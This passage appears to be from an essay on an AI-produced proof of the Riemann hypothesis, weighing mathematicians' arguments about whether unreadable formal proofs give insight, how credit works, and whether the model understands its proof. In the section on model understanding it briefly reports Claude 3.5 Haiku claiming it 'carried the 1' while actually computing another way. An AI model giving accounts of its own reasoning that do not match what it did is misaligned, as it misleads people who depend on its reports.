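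The problems AI had solved may simply have been the ones that happened to be easy for it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians trying to work out what made Erdős's questions so vulnerable. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, for decades, as the challenge to watch. A week before the announcement, forecasters were still predicting that it would be solved in 2035.

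The sceptical account therefore covers every case only if "retrieval" includes combining techniques from distant fields and "search" includes good judgement about where to look. With definitions that broad, it no longer predicts what models will fail at. To separate the possibilities, Gowers suggests training weaker models with little access to the mathematical literature, giving them a carefully designed set of problems, and seeing which kinds they solve. He would also be convinced by a proof like the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about avoiding patterns in sets of points, which introduced a method he had never thought of trying. Nobody can say whether the Riemann proof is like that until people have understood it.

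### Does a proof have to give insight?

Some critics deny that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. Traditionally, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. A proof also gives you a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone, since in principle you can go through it yourself. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual defence is that an expert could fill in every step and turn them into formal proofs. This defence treats the formal proof as the ideal, and De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

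The definition does not affect whether the hypothesis is true, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs contain errors which a computer would catch. Their point about trust is weaker for Lean than it looks, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers, and dozens of people did. These people have to trust the software, but not Alpöge or Claude. De Toffoli and Duede are clearly right, though, that running the checkers doesn't give them an idea of *why* the hypothesis is true.

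The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, summarises a wider problem that Tao sees. Solving problems, building theories, training people and developing understanding support one another, so any one of them could serve as a proxy for the others. Tao links this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. AI is now starting to separate these activities.

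In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis gives an example of how proving a theorem can differ from understanding. He counts a theorem in an old preprint among his best work, although it was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other people later built on those definitions, but he became better known for using them to solve a classical problem, because mathematicians give credit for theorems and not for definitions. When AI can produce theorems easily, credit for theorems no longer reflects the work he thinks matters most.

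Some mathematicians who use the tools every day agree with only part of this. Idrissi asks models to look for references, suggest approaches and prove things, then asks two or three other models to look for flaws in a promising argument. He writes that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if he learns nothing from the proof. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still didn't see why the answer was true, he would consider the work unfinished.

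The number theorist Brian Conrad went further and called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, disagreed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on his blog written as Persiflage (2026), he asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Conrad's rule made sense when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that is no longer the case. Calegari first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book off a library shelf so that everyone can read it. After a reader objected, he agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted that he does not know how to judge the achievement. A commenter added that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a human result that mathematicians nevertheless accept.

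Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares proofs with software. People use a neural network that beats grandmasters at chess, although nobody can tell from its numbers what it has learned about chess. Mathematicians say that a proof is a sequence of formal steps, which would make an unreadable proof just as acceptable. Yet they have never submitted articles in that form, and Nesterov calls the official definition a convenient lie. Computers now produce proofs that fit the definition literally.

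Some of this gap should close. Rubinstein posted a first guide to the Riemann proof the day after its release and a second draft, 265 pages long, a day later. That draft still reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a talk about the proof in Cambridge packed the lecture theatre. Experts did manage to work through the weaker result about the zeros, so people can come to understand a proof found by AI.

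### What the model understands

None of this settles whether Claude understands the proof. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is about insight for people, and a system might understand a subject well even if people find its proof opaque. A model can also write a clear explanation without having used the ideas in it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1 but had actually added by a different method. Readable proofs would therefore satisfy many of the critics without showing whether the model understands them.

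The evidence that the model understands is mixed. Alpöge reports that the method extended easily from the zeta function to a family of related functions, and Mitchell treats carrying an idea over to a new setting as one sign of understanding. Claude also helped shorten the proof to less than half a per cent of its length without changing what it proves. This may show some sense of which parts are essential, but Alpöge had said that most of the original was probably unnecessary, and cutting unused material takes less insight than finding a simpler idea.

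However, Idrissi finds the models' explanations poor. The models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a passing phrase. He has also seen little sign that they can build a theory over a long period or choose which results to organise a paper around. His judgement dates from early October and concerns his own use, which may not match what Anthropic's models did for Alpöge.

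Lean allows a more direct test of understanding. Researchers could weaken one assumption deep inside the proof and ask the model, before it runs any code, which later steps will fail and whether a different argument would repair them. Someone who understands a proof can usually answer such questions, and researchers could use Lean to check the model's answers.
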